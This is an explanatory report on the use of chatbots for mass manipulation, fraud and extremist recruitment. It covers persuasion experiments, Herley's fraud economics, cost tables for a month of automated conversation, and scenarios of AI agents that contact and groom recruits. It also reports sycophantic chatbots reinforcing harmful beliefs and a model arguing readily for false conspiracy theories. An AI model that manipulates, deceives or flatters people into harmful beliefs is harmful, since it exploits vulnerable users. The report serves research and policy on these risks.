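# Using language models to target vulnerable people at scale: persuasion, social engineering and AI-run radicalisation

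## What automated targeting means and who has warned of it

A large language model is a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to produce text, and a chatbot is a language model set up for conversation. Automated targeting is the use of chatbots to hold manipulative conversations with many people at once, especially people who are isolated or otherwise easy to influence. The operator is the person or group that runs the campaign, and a target is anyone the operator tries to influence. Some operators want money, while others might want to draw people into an extremist movement or push them towards violence.

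Such campaigns are feared because chatbots may remove the limit that human labour has always placed on how many people can be targeted personally. A leaflet or a video can reach a million people but cannot reply to them. A recruiter or fraudster can reply, and can remember a target's divorce and ask about it, but can keep up only so many conversations in a day.

In *When AI Agents Recruit* (2026), Kenneth Yeo, who studies political violence at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, describes how extremists recruited before chatbots. Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, a Malaysian who had gone to Syria as a foreign fighter, was among Islamic State's most influential recruiters in Southeast Asia in 2015 and 2016. He talked to sympathisers over Facebook and Telegram, more informally than the group's official channels did, and his influence reportedly helped to radicalise people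 involved in a June 2016 attack on a bar in Selangor. Tom Metzger, an American neo-Nazi, cultivated young men in a similarly personal way in the 1970s. Yeo calls this kind of recruitment labour-intensive and hard to repeat at scale, and argues that chatbots reduce the labour. They may not have the same influence as Wanndy, whose followers saw him as a religious authority and who had gone to the war he was talking about.

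### Persuasion, manipulation and related terms

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them. Most of it is harmless, so it matters where manipulation begins. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), El-Sayed and colleagues distinguished manipulation from rational persuasion by method. Rationally persuasive AI relies on relevant facts, sound reasoning and other trustworthy evidence, while manipulative AI exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information.

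*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) restates the distinction between persuasion and manipulation from the target's side. In rational persuasion, the persuader's goals are open, the target has room to think, and the evidence persuades only if it holds up to the target's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens that scrutiny. Deception, the deliberate causing of false beliefs, is one form of manipulation. Coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, and nudging, which changes how the options are presented, are separate categories.

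The requirement that persuaders be open about their goals matters more in a long conversation than in a single message. Suppose a recruiter sends a lonely man accurate news reports of a massacre, one every evening for months, and never says why. No single message misrepresents anything, but the exchange isn't rational persuasion as Akbulut and colleagues define it, because the recruiter hides the purpose. A fact-checker reading the messages one at a time would miss that.

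They also distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Every attempt at manipulation causes process harm, because it fails to respect the target's capacity to decide. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt works and the resulting belief or act is bad for the target. In their experiments, the frequency of a model's manipulative cues did not consistently predict how far it swayed people. A highly manipulative campaign can therefore achieve very little, and counting its manipulative messages is a poor way to measure its danger.

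Social engineering means deceiving people into giving up money, information or access, and it covers most of what fraudsters do. Radicalisation is the process of coming to hold extremist beliefs, and mobilisation is the step from holding those beliefs to preparing or committing violence. Radicalisation need not lead to mobilisation, so evidence that a conversation changed someone's opinions does not show that it brought them closer to an attack.

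Vulnerability is any lasting or temporary condition that makes a person easier to influence against their own interests. A learning disability may do so for a lifetime and a bereavement for a few months, so the group of vulnerable people changes over time and nobody could list its members in advance.

### Three situations that people confuse

Public discussion of chatbots and violence tends to run together three situations. They differ mainly in whose purpose drives the conversation.

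In an operator-run campaign, somebody deploys chatbots against other people. The targets usually do not know the operator's purpose, and they may not know that they are talking to a machine.

In reinforcement, a person talks to an ordinary commercial chatbot and becomes more convinced of something harmful. There is no operator. The company that built the chatbot wants customers, and the harmful idea generally comes from the user. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users or flatter them, contributes to this, as does the growth of companion chatbots, which companies design for an ongoing emotional relationship with the user. Kye Allen, a researcher on far-right extremism, compares the result to a hall of mirrors. Allen (2025) argues in *You Talkin' to Me?* that this more solitary process, though rare, may be the more likely danger in the near term.

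Practical help is a separate category, in which a person who already intends a crime asks a chatbot how to carry it out, much as an earlier plotter might have consulted a manual. Most recent cases that make headlines are of this type. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), reports at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. The paper studies AI's operational role in those plots, so the figure is a reason to worry about what chatbots will explain, but it should not be read as a count of people whom chatbots recruited.

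Automated targeting means only the operator-run campaign. Reinforcement cases are evidence about it because they give some idea of what weeks of talking with an agreeable chatbot can do to a person. They could overstate the danger from operators, because the users opened the app themselves and often already held the belief, whereas an operator would have to find the target and might meet resistance. They could also understate it, because an operator could set a chatbot to push a belief, which commercial developers mostly try to prevent. The public mainly hears of these cases when something has gone badly wrong, so they are little help in estimating how often similar conversations do no harm.

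### Hall's "terrorist chatbot"

The most prominent official warning came from Jonathan Hall KC, a barrister who served as the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation from May 2019 to November 2026. The reviewer reports to Parliament on how terrorism laws are working and has access to secret material.

In January 2024 Hall called for new laws, arguing that only humans can commit terrorism offences and that it is hard to hold anyone legally responsible for what a chatbot generates (LBC, *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots*, 2024). He based part of his case on conversations he had, posing as a member of the public, with several chatbots on Character.ai, a site where users create personas for others to chat with. One persona, which its creator described as a senior Islamic State commander, tried to recruit him. Hall also built a short-lived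 Osama bin Laden chatbot, which readily professed extremist beliefs. Allen (2025), in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, calls the experiment crude but telling, and adds that the commander persona's creator seems to have meant it as satire or provocation.

Hall set out the full argument in July 2025, in an annex to his annual report, *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (2025). He sorted the possible terrorist harms of generative AI into seven categories, including propaganda, help with attacks and evasion of content moderation, and judged chatbot radicalisation the most difficult. In his account, a chatbot is patient, friendly and always available, and it uses earlier parts of a conversation to interpret later ones. Unlike a noisy extremist forum, it responds to one person. Hall thought a "closed loop" could develop between chatbot and user, most likely with lonely and unhappy people who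 were already looking for extreme answers and had nobody to contradict them.

He also outlined more organised versions. Many chatbots together could simulate a supportive group. At least in theory, he noted, chatbots could also screen the people they talked to and pass likely recruits on to human radicalisers.

The closed loop also makes the legal problem hard. British offences of encouraging terrorism depend on one person's words reaching other people, and in a private exchange between a human and a machine, nobody publishes anything. Hall concluded that terrorism law leaves such a conversation entirely unrestricted unless the human begins preparing an attack or ends up possessing instructional material. In December 2025 the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, agreed in *Response to the 2023 annual report* (2025) to take the recommendation on AI into the government's wider legislative plans.

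Hall knew of no chatbot that anyone had designed to radicalise people for terrorism. The one case he could cite was that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle after conversations with a companion chatbot, but that chatbot was a virtual girlfriend with no recruiter behind it. Hall also pointed out that a chatbot's output depends overwhelmingly on what the user asks, which would make it a poor recruiter. A bin Laden persona, for example, will supply a recipe for lemon sponge on request. This is probably less of an obstacle than it looks, since a persona's creator can give it an agenda. Two far-right personas that Allen tried on Character.ai kept to their ideology and pushed the user towards it.

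Hall's case is weaker where he treats the popularity of "sex-chatbots" as a warning that terrorist chatbots could follow. Allen reasonably objects that romance with a machine is a distinct phenomenon and that its popularity is weak evidence about terrorism. Allen thinks a better guide is the language models criminals have already developed, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, because if fraudsters and hackers can do it, a capable terrorist organisation could too.

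Allen also disputes a factual claim by Hall, who had written that he knew of no case anywhere except Chail's in which a chatbot appeared to have conversed about attack-planning. By December 2025, Allen could list several plots and attacks from that year alone in which the perpetrators had used AI for practical help with planning. But Allen still regarded Chail's as the only confirmed case of a chatbot contributing to someone's self-radicalisation towards political violence, with a possible second case before the French courts.

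Allen concluded overall that terrorist chatbots were "more a spectre than a reality", partly because of their limited reach. Somebody has to find a persona on a website, open it and keep talking, and the people who do so may be those who were already interested. Recruitment by this route would stay limited until chatbots could seek people out.

### Yeo's recruiting agents

Yeo's scenario involves AI agents, which Hall had expressly left out of his analysis. These are systems built on language models that can plan a task, divide it into parts, use digital tools and complete the work with little supervision. Yeo imagines an "agentic proselytiser" that leaves only the strategy to the human recruiter. It would identify people who may be open to radicalisation, contact them through invented personas, build trust with each one over time and draw them into private extremist communities.

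Yeo claims that this would allow more people to be approached, with better selection and less effort. He does not claim that it would change how radicalisation works. He argues that the system is feasible only if AI is persuasive and can make a credible first contact, which requires working accounts on the platforms people use. His policy proposals concentrate on that first contact. He treats persuasiveness as already demonstrated by existing systems, which is hasty, because persuading someone in an experiment is a very different task from drawing a stranger into an extremist movement.

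Despite the urgency of the scenario, Yeo writes that there is "currently no evidence of the organised use of chatbots for radicalisation". His article cites sources consulted as late as May 2026. The reports that come closest to contradicting him, before and since, do not establish such use.

Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, told a Senate committee in September 2025 that people in nihilistic online communities were using chatbots and "releasing them" because they worked faster than humans. If accurate, that would be an operator-run campaign or close to one. But when Allen examined the remark that December, there was no public information about the investigations behind it, and it was unclear whom Patel considered a nihilistic extremist.

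The newer evidence comes from Nigeria. Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, reported on a Cambridge University study in which former fighters of the jihadist group said that AI had helped with bomb-making, planning and propaganda, and that foreign operatives had trained them to use it. The ICCT researchers, describing the same study, add that jihadist groups give their regional affiliates training and guidelines on generative AI. But the chatbot users were the group's own members, so most of this is practical help on a larger scale. The evidence still weakens the assumption that such groups are too disorganised or too suspicious of the technology to adopt it systematically.

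The absence of evidence counts more strongly against the existence of large campaigns than of small ones. A private conversation leaves no public post for a researcher to find, and a target who has come to trust the other party has little reason to report it, so a small experiment could easily go unnoticed. A campaign that messaged tens of thousands of strangers would be harder to hide, because some of them would complain. Yeo's statement also covers only radicalisation, not fraud, where an operator needs no ideology and can measure success by the money made.

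Whatever the operator's aim, a campaign has to take a target through the same four stages: contact, sustained conversation, changed belief and action. In fraud, the target may only need to believe that the other person is real, and the action is a payment. In extremism, the belief is an ideology or a grievance, and the action is violence. People drop out at every stage. If an operator contacts *N* people, *r* is the share who reply and keep talking, *b* is the share of those whose beliefs change enough, and *a* is the share of those who then act, the campaign produces *N* × *r* × *b* × *a* acts. As an illustration, 100,000 contacts would produce an expected 0.1 acts if 1 per cent of people passed each of the three later stages, and 100 acts if 10 per cent did. Cheap chatbots let an operator raise *N*, and perhaps *r*, but the danger depends just as much on *b* and *a*.

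## How cheaper conversations change who is worth targeting

For an operator who wants money, contacting more people pays only if the few who hand it over cover the cost of everyone who does not. Cormac Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, worked out the consequences at Microsoft Research, long before chatbots could hold a convincing conversation. A fraudster has to choose which strangers to approach without knowing who will pay. That means sometimes spending effort on people who never pay, and sometimes passing over people who would have. Over a whole campaign, the expected return is

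N × (d·t·G − (1 − d)·f·C)

N is the size of the population, and d is the share of it that would pay if approached. The operator approaches a share t of those people and a share f of everyone else. G is the net gain from each success, and C is the cost of each approach that fails.

The simplest strategy is to approach everyone, which makes t and f both 1. The campaign then profits only if d is greater than C/(G + C). If a success brings in $2,000 and a failed approach costs $20 of somebody's time, the campaign breaks even when about 1 per cent of people would pay. If a failed approach costs 20 cents, about 0.01 per cent is enough, or one person in 10,000.

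If 1,000 people in a population of a million would pay, an operator who spent $20 approaching each person would gain $2 million from the 1,000 and lose almost $20 million on the rest, so the campaign wouldn't be worth running. At 20 cents an approach, the losses would fall to about $200,000 and the campaign would make $1.8 million. The 1,000 are equally gullible in both cases, but at $20 the expense of finding them among the other 999,000 protects them.

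Fraudsters can usually make more money by approaching only the people who look like better prospects. In one of Herley's examples, 1 per cent of the population would pay, and a success is worth nine times the cost of a failure. The most profitable strategy reaches only 34 per cent of the people who would pay, because pursuing the rest would mean approaching too many similar people who would not. The same equations imply that if failures became eleven times cheaper, the best strategy would reach 82 per cent of those who would pay. It would also contact 18 per cent of those who would never pay, up from 1.3 per cent.

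An absurd story about West African millions saves a fraudster work. The first email costs almost nothing to send, but every reply starts a correspondence that takes up the fraudster's time, and the absurd story puts off nearly everyone who would have seen through the fraud later. Herley argues that a more plausible email would bring in more replies, including more from people who would pay, but less profit. Chatbots weaken the reason for using an absurd story. If a correspondence costs pennies, an operator can open with a believable story and keep talking to people who have doubts, even though most of them will drop out.

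Cheaper approaches also make fraud less financially risky. By Herley's calculation, an operator who has $10,000, spends $20 on each approach and succeeds once in a thousand tries has about a 60 per cent chance of running out of money before the first success. At 20 cents an approach, the same money pays for 50,000 tries, and the operator is almost certain to succeed at least once. More attempts also help the operator learn whom to target. Herley argued that fraudsters looking for rare victims need experience of many earlier ones to recognise the next. Fifty thousand attempts would supply about fifty examples, although Herley thought a really accurate selection method might need hundreds.

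*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), which deals with hacking and blackmail, similarly concludes that many more people may need the precautions that used to matter mainly for senior officials, dissidents and the rich. The attacks it described were probably still too expensive to be profitable at 2025 prices, but models, unlike human workers, get cheaper over time.

### What a month of conversation costs

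To estimate C for a long conversation, suppose the chatbot and the target each send 20 messages a day for four weeks, or 560 apiece. Suppose also that the chatbot's messages run to 50 words and the target's to 25. Those are roughly the average lengths in the political conversations between chatbots and survey participants in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025).

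Providers charge for both input and output by the token, which is a word or a piece of one, and 1.4 tokens per word is a reasonable allowance. Before writing each message, the model has to process the whole conversation so far, along with perhaps 1,000 tokens of instructions, so over the month it would take in about 17 million tokens and produce 39,000.

OpenAI charges 10 cents per million tokens of input and 50 cents per million of output for GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the same rates for Claude Haiku 5.5. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists what the company charges to run V4 Flash, an open-weight model. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks model prices, puts GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, two of the strongest models, at $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output. A person who spent one minute on each message would need a little over nine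 hours to write about 550 messages.

| Who or what writes the messages | Price | Cost of the month | Break-even share of people if G is $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 in, $0.50 out | $1.72 | 0.09% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, off-peak | $0.22 in, $0.66 out | $3.77 | 0.19% |
| A person on the US federal minimum wage | $7.25 an hour | $68 | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 in, $40 out | $138 | 6.4% |

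The cheapest models would cost about a fortieth as much as the person and the strongest twice as much, so the saving depends on a cheap model being good enough for the job.

The estimate is rough, and the assumption about memory matters most. If the operator kept a summary instead of the full transcript, and each request came to 5,000 tokens, the cheapest option would cost about 30 cents. Providers also give large discounts on text that a model has recently processed, but Anthropic stores such text for an hour at most, so a slow conversation would often miss the discount. Willison warns that prices per token are hard to compare because some models write far more reasoning than others before they answer. Adding 500 tokens of reasoning to every message would raise the cost of the cheapest option by 14 cents.

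Few targets would last the month, and those who left early would cost very little because the transcript would still be short. A conversation that ended after one day would cost about half a cent, compared with $2.42 for twenty minutes of a person's time. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Megan Squire (2026) used models to play both the fraudster and the buyer on an online marketplace, and measured a total cost of $18.12 for 1,200 short conversations, or about 1.5 cents each. These are actual token costs, but the buyers were models, so their readiness to pay is no guide to how people would behave.

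These prices have fallen quickly. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest version of that model, by roughly 80 per cent. The month of conversation would have cost about $17 before the cut and $3.45 after it. Prices can also rise, and Google scheduled the prices of two of its Gemini 4 models to double on 1 December.

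The cost of human labour is less certain. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) valued an attacker's time at $100 an hour, which would bring the cost for the month to more than $900. But UN investigators estimate that criminals have forced hundreds of thousands of trafficked people to run online scams, according to Squire. An operator who pays such workers little or nothing would save much less by replacing them.

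### What still costs money when talk is cheap

Cheaper conversations lower the share of people who must give in for a campaign to break even, but they do not by themselves raise the share who do. For an operator who contacts everyone, Herley's d is r × b × a, where r is the share of people who reply, b is the share of those who then change their beliefs, and a is the share of those who then act. If 10 per cent pass each stage, d is 0.1 per cent, and an operator who gains $2,000 from each success can spend up to $2 per contact without losing money. If 1 per cent pass each stage, d is one in a million and the limit is a fifth of a cent, which has to cover everything from accounts to collecting the money.

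In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) argues that all of these costs must be counted, because if attacks cost nothing, criminals would attack everybody continuously and spam would overwhelm all other traffic.

Getting a reply may be the largest expense. Chen and colleagues paid about 5 cents per conversation for the model, but when they found people through adverts on Meta's platforms, each conversation cost $3.68 in total, nearly all of it spent on getting people to talk. They then offered $1 to people who would chat. Under 1 per cent of those who saw that advert (73 of 8,253) said at least two things to the chatbot. If each approach in the earlier example cost $3.68 instead of 20 cents, the break-even share would rise eighteenfold, to 0.18 per cent.

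Those figures come from a university's open invitation to talk to a chatbot, so they are a rough guide to fraud. A fraudster can promise love or profit, and can message strangers without buying adverts. But messaging strangers takes accounts and phone numbers, which platforms and phone companies can shut down. Squire did not test this part of the crime, and points out that a working scam needs an account that survives moderation and a way to move the money.

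Moving the money is often the hard part of fraud. Banks can reverse most transfers once somebody discovers a fraud, so thieves who break into bank accounts rely on money mules, people who receive stolen money, often without knowing it is stolen, and pass it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Thieves can use each mule for only one or two transfers, and Herley concludes that the difficulty of finding mules limits the trade in stolen bank passwords more than the difficulty of stealing the passwords does. Chatbots might make mules slightly easier to find, since criminals recruit some of them through fake job offers and romance scams.

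An operator whose approach fails can lose an account as well as time. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) describes fraudsters looking for signs that the other party is not a real victim before they expose fragile infrastructure. They have reason to look, because scambaiters pose as victims to waste fraudsters' time and gather intelligence. *Send to which account?* (2025) evaluates automated scambaiting, using a language model that took part in 2,638 exchanges with real scammers over five months, totalling 18,797 messages.

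In Herley's model, decoys work by lowering d, the share of targets who are viable victims. Where victims are already very rare, a tenfold fall in d can cut the number of them a fraudster can profitably find by a factor of a thousand. That calculation assumes a success is worth 100 times the cost of a failure, and the effect would be smaller with chatbots, which make failures cheaper. An automated operator would also lose little by talking to a decoy for a week. Decoys would probably do more damage by getting the operator to reveal payment accounts, which banks could then close.

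Human attention and trust may prove scarcer than labour. A lonely person can keep up only so many intimate conversations, so operators who find the same person compete. Herley observes that mass campaigns also attract notice, which alerts defenders and brings in rivals. If people come to distrust friendly strangers, d falls for every operator, yet no single operator gains much by holding back. How much that distrust would protect people is uncertain. Fraudsters were still sending Nigerian scam emails after many people associated Nigeria with scams, because they needed only the few who had not heard or did not care.

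### Operators who do not need a profit

All of this applies to attackers who want money. An extremist group comes closer to a limiting case in Herley's 2012 paper, in which an attacker with infinite resources who places infinite value on each success should approach everyone. No real group has infinite resources, but one that cares about a cause can run at a loss for years, and it may value a single attack more than any sum its members could have earned. It also doesn't need to collect money from its targets, so the shortage of money mules does not hold it back.

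The cost of each conversation determines how many people an operator trying to incite violence can approach. With $10,000, the operator could approach 500 people at $20 each or 50,000 at 20 cents each. If one in a million of those people went on to commit violence, the expected number of attackers would rise from 0.0005 to 0.05. Even after this hundredfold increase, the most likely result would be no attackers. The one-in-a-million rate is only an illustration, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

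The danger of discovery probably limits an ideological operator more than a fraudster. Herley assumed that online attackers run a negligible risk of arrest. A group seeking recruits for violence can't assume that, because one message to an informant or a worried parent could expose everyone involved, and each extra message makes such a mistake more likely. This risk could matter far more to the group than the price of the tokens, giving it a reason to limit how many people it contacts even when it could afford to contact more. The group would also find it harder to learn which approaches work. A fraudster finds out whenever somebody pays, while a recruiter might wait months without knowing whether a target who agrees with everything would ever act.

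## How far chatbots change people's beliefs

Cheap conversations are useful to an operator only if some of them change what people believe. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from survey experiments in which a chatbot openly argues for a position. Participants typically rate their agreement with a statement, talk to the chatbot for several minutes and then rate the statement again. A control group has no conversation, or chats about something unrelated, so that researchers can subtract any change that the chatbot's arguments didn't cause.

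### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for one side of a political issue, and rated their agreement with that side from 0 to 100. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and about nine minutes. The conversations moved people an average of 9.4 points towards the chatbot's side, and 15.2 points among those who had disagreed at the start.

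Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word text by the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), a US study, found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, so the benefit of dialogue may depend on how the model uses it.

Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the models and their instructions to find out which changes made a difference.

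| Change | Points added to the effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the original training | 1.6 |
| A newer GPT-4o of the same size, with different further training | 3.5 |
| Further training to pick persuasive replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| The same further training (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Instructions to rely on facts, instead of simply to be persuasive | 2.3 |
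| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than the further training developers gave it. With such training, the persuasive effect of a version of Meta's Llama with only 8 billion parameters rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the GPT-4o of August 2024. The strongest models are far more expensive to run than the cheapest, so an operator has little reason to pay for one if a small model can argue nearly as well. But these results come from nine-minute arguments about policy, and pretending to be somebody's friend for a month may require a more capable model.

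Of eight strategies, telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best. Two techniques that human campaigners use, deep canvassing and reframing an issue in moral terms, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion across all conditions.

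Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Across all the conversations, 81 per cent of claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62 per cent when the model was instructed to rely on facts and 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining everything that increased persuasion would shift people's views by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among those initially opposed. About 30 per cent of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate.

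The persuasion does not seem to have come from the false claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to keep producing claims runs out of sound ones, which would not hinder an operator who does not care about the truth.

### What an effect in points means

An average effect of 10 points on a 100-point scale can come from very different changes. Everybody might move from 45 to 55, or one person in ten might move from 0 to 100 while the other nine don't change. An operator needs to know *b*, the share of people whose beliefs change enough to be useful, but *b* can't be calculated from the average alone.

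The same effect can also look large or small depending on how researchers express it. In Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, some participants had one openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Their attitudes moved by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), which was only half a point on a five-point scale. Yet when the researchers treated a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes-or-no vote, the result shifted by 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot had argued. Presumably many participants were already close to switching sides, so a small change in attitude was enough to change their vote.

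A chatbot's effect on a whole population is its average effect on the people who talk to it, multiplied by the share of the population who do. Suppose that 1 per cent of an electorate of 10 million talked to a persuasive chatbot and that support for a candidate rose by 10 percentage points among them. The candidate would gain 10,000 supporters, or 0.1 per cent of the electorate, which could decide only a very close election. Somebody trying to provoke a few acts of violence would need to change a few people's beliefs drastically, and would gain little from slightly shifting the opinions of a million.

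### Elections and contests with human persuaders

Opinions about a presidential candidate are probably firmer than opinions about most policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, December 2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' opinions of candidates in elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that more than 2,000 people in the American experiment talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. One of the chatbots moved opposing voters 3.9 points towards its candidate. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, chatbots in all three countries moved potential voters towards the candidate they liked less.

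David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, told Scientific American that such results go against the usual view that people's minds about politics are exceedingly hard to change. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that recent models were more persuasive than standard campaign adverts. But as Nature Asia (2025) pointed out, Lin's participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effect would appear in a real campaign. In their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) also worried about accuracy, because models told to remain truthful still spread inaccurate claims, and did so unevenly.

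Earlier studies don't establish whether an operator would persuade people better with chatbots or with hired workers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled these studies and found widely varying results that depended largely on context. Many such comparisons are also weakened because the human persuaders had no reason to try hard.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who were paid to persuade. In the first experiment, which involved 1,242 people, some participants earned money for answering a ten-question quiz correctly. Claude or a human persuader tried to talk some of them into particular answers, which were sometimes wrong. People who took the quiz alone got about 30 per cent of the answers wrong. That rose to 38 per cent when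 a human argued for wrong answers and 45 per cent when Claude did. In a second experiment, DeepSeek V3 was no more persuasive than humans overall but was better at persuading people to choose wrong answers.

Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its advantage faded as it lost roughly a point with every question and the humans' success held steady. Quiz takers who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one were less likely to go along with it afterwards. Those who resisted a human persuader in the same way did not become warier of that person. If this carries over to longer relationships, a chatbot that lies to a target every day for a month gives the target many chances to stop trusting it, although a false claim about a stranger's life or a distant war is harder to check than a quiz answer.

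Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested chatbots against much stronger human persuaders, including professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, competing for prizes of up to £1,000. Ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points, the fundraisers by 6.9, the debaters by 8.3 and the chatbots by about 13. After being coached with the help of the AI that had beaten them, the debaters moved opinions by 9.7 points, an improvement small enough to be due to chance.

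The chatbots beat the debaters by producing more text. They replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the chatbot did no better than the coached debaters.

This weakens the case that an operator would get superhuman persuasion for pennies. A chatbot posing as a friend or lover could hardly answer every message with 300 words within a second. With messages of about 50 words, it might persuade about as well as a coached champion debater. It would still be far more persuasive than the typical person an operator could hire, and a cheap model costs much less.

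### The dispute over personalisation

Researchers disagree about how much more persuasive a chatbot is when it knows something about the person it is talking to, partly because they mean different things by personalisation.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) tested personalisation by matching messages to psychological traits. Its studies, with 1,788 participants in total, used OpenAI's models to write product adverts, health messages and political appeals. In the first, people compared an iPhone advert written for extraverts with one written for introverts, and the more extraverted they were, the more they tended to prefer the extraverts' version. Matching also worked for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. However, preferring one advert to another doesn't show that someone has changed their mind,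 and participants had no conversation with the model. The rival advert was also aimed at the opposite sort of person, which made the test easier than a comparison with a good general advert.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 participants held short, structured debates with either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents were given six facts about the participant, which the paper calls personalisation: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81 per cent higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. Odds of 1.81 to 1 mean that, where one of the two opponents was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they were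 equally good. They do not mean that 81 per cent more people changed their minds. Without the facts, GPT-4 had no statistically reliable advantage over humans, and human debaters were no more persuasive when they had the facts.

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also trained them on nine demographic and political details. None of these methods increased the change in participants' opinions by as much as 1 point.

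The two results can be partly reconciled. Only 150 of Salvi's participants debated a GPT-4 that had their details, and the margin of error on the 81 per cent runs from 26 to 161 per cent. Salvi's GPT-4 also had to keep to one or two sentences at each stage, whereas Hackenburg's chatbots had room to present a lot of evidence. Knowing a person's background may help more when there is little space for facts, although neither study tested this. A chatbot given no personal information in advance can also respond to whatever someone tells it during the conversation. Hackenburg's 0.4 points therefore measure what advance information adds to the tailoring that any dialogue allows.

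Other studies give operators little reason to spend money on personal data. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from tailoring messages. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an AI assistant argued against experts' recommendations on everyday decisions, and people tended to follow the assistant even when it knew nothing about them.

None of this research tests persuasion using a long record of what a person has confided, which an operator would have after a month. *Tailored to you* (2026) comes somewhat closer. In that study, 992 people asked models for advice every day for five days, and some of the models drew on their earlier conversations. Personalisation affected how people sought advice and shared information, but this is only indirect evidence about persuasion.

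### Conspiracy theories, for and against

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that talking to a chatbot could reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. According to *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI that summarises their work, dialogues tailored to each participant cut belief by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted two months. The finding has held up, with Velez and colleagues citing an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials.

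*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) showed that the dialogues work even when people think they are talking to a human, so the effect doesn't depend on people knowing that the arguments come from a machine. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested which elements of the dialogues matter by removing one at a time. A chatbot that offered relevant facts and counterarguments, but had no instructions to persuade, still reduced belief by 11.6 points. Warning participants that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. The effect was much weaker only when the chatbot had to argue without evidence or reasoned counterargument.

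If chatbots change beliefs by presenting evidence, they might be persuasive only when they argue for the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this on 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued either for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o that lacked safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. The difference in size between these effects was small enough to be due to chance. The ordinary GPT-4o argued for the theories just as readily and had similar effects, although about 90 per cent of the theories were false.

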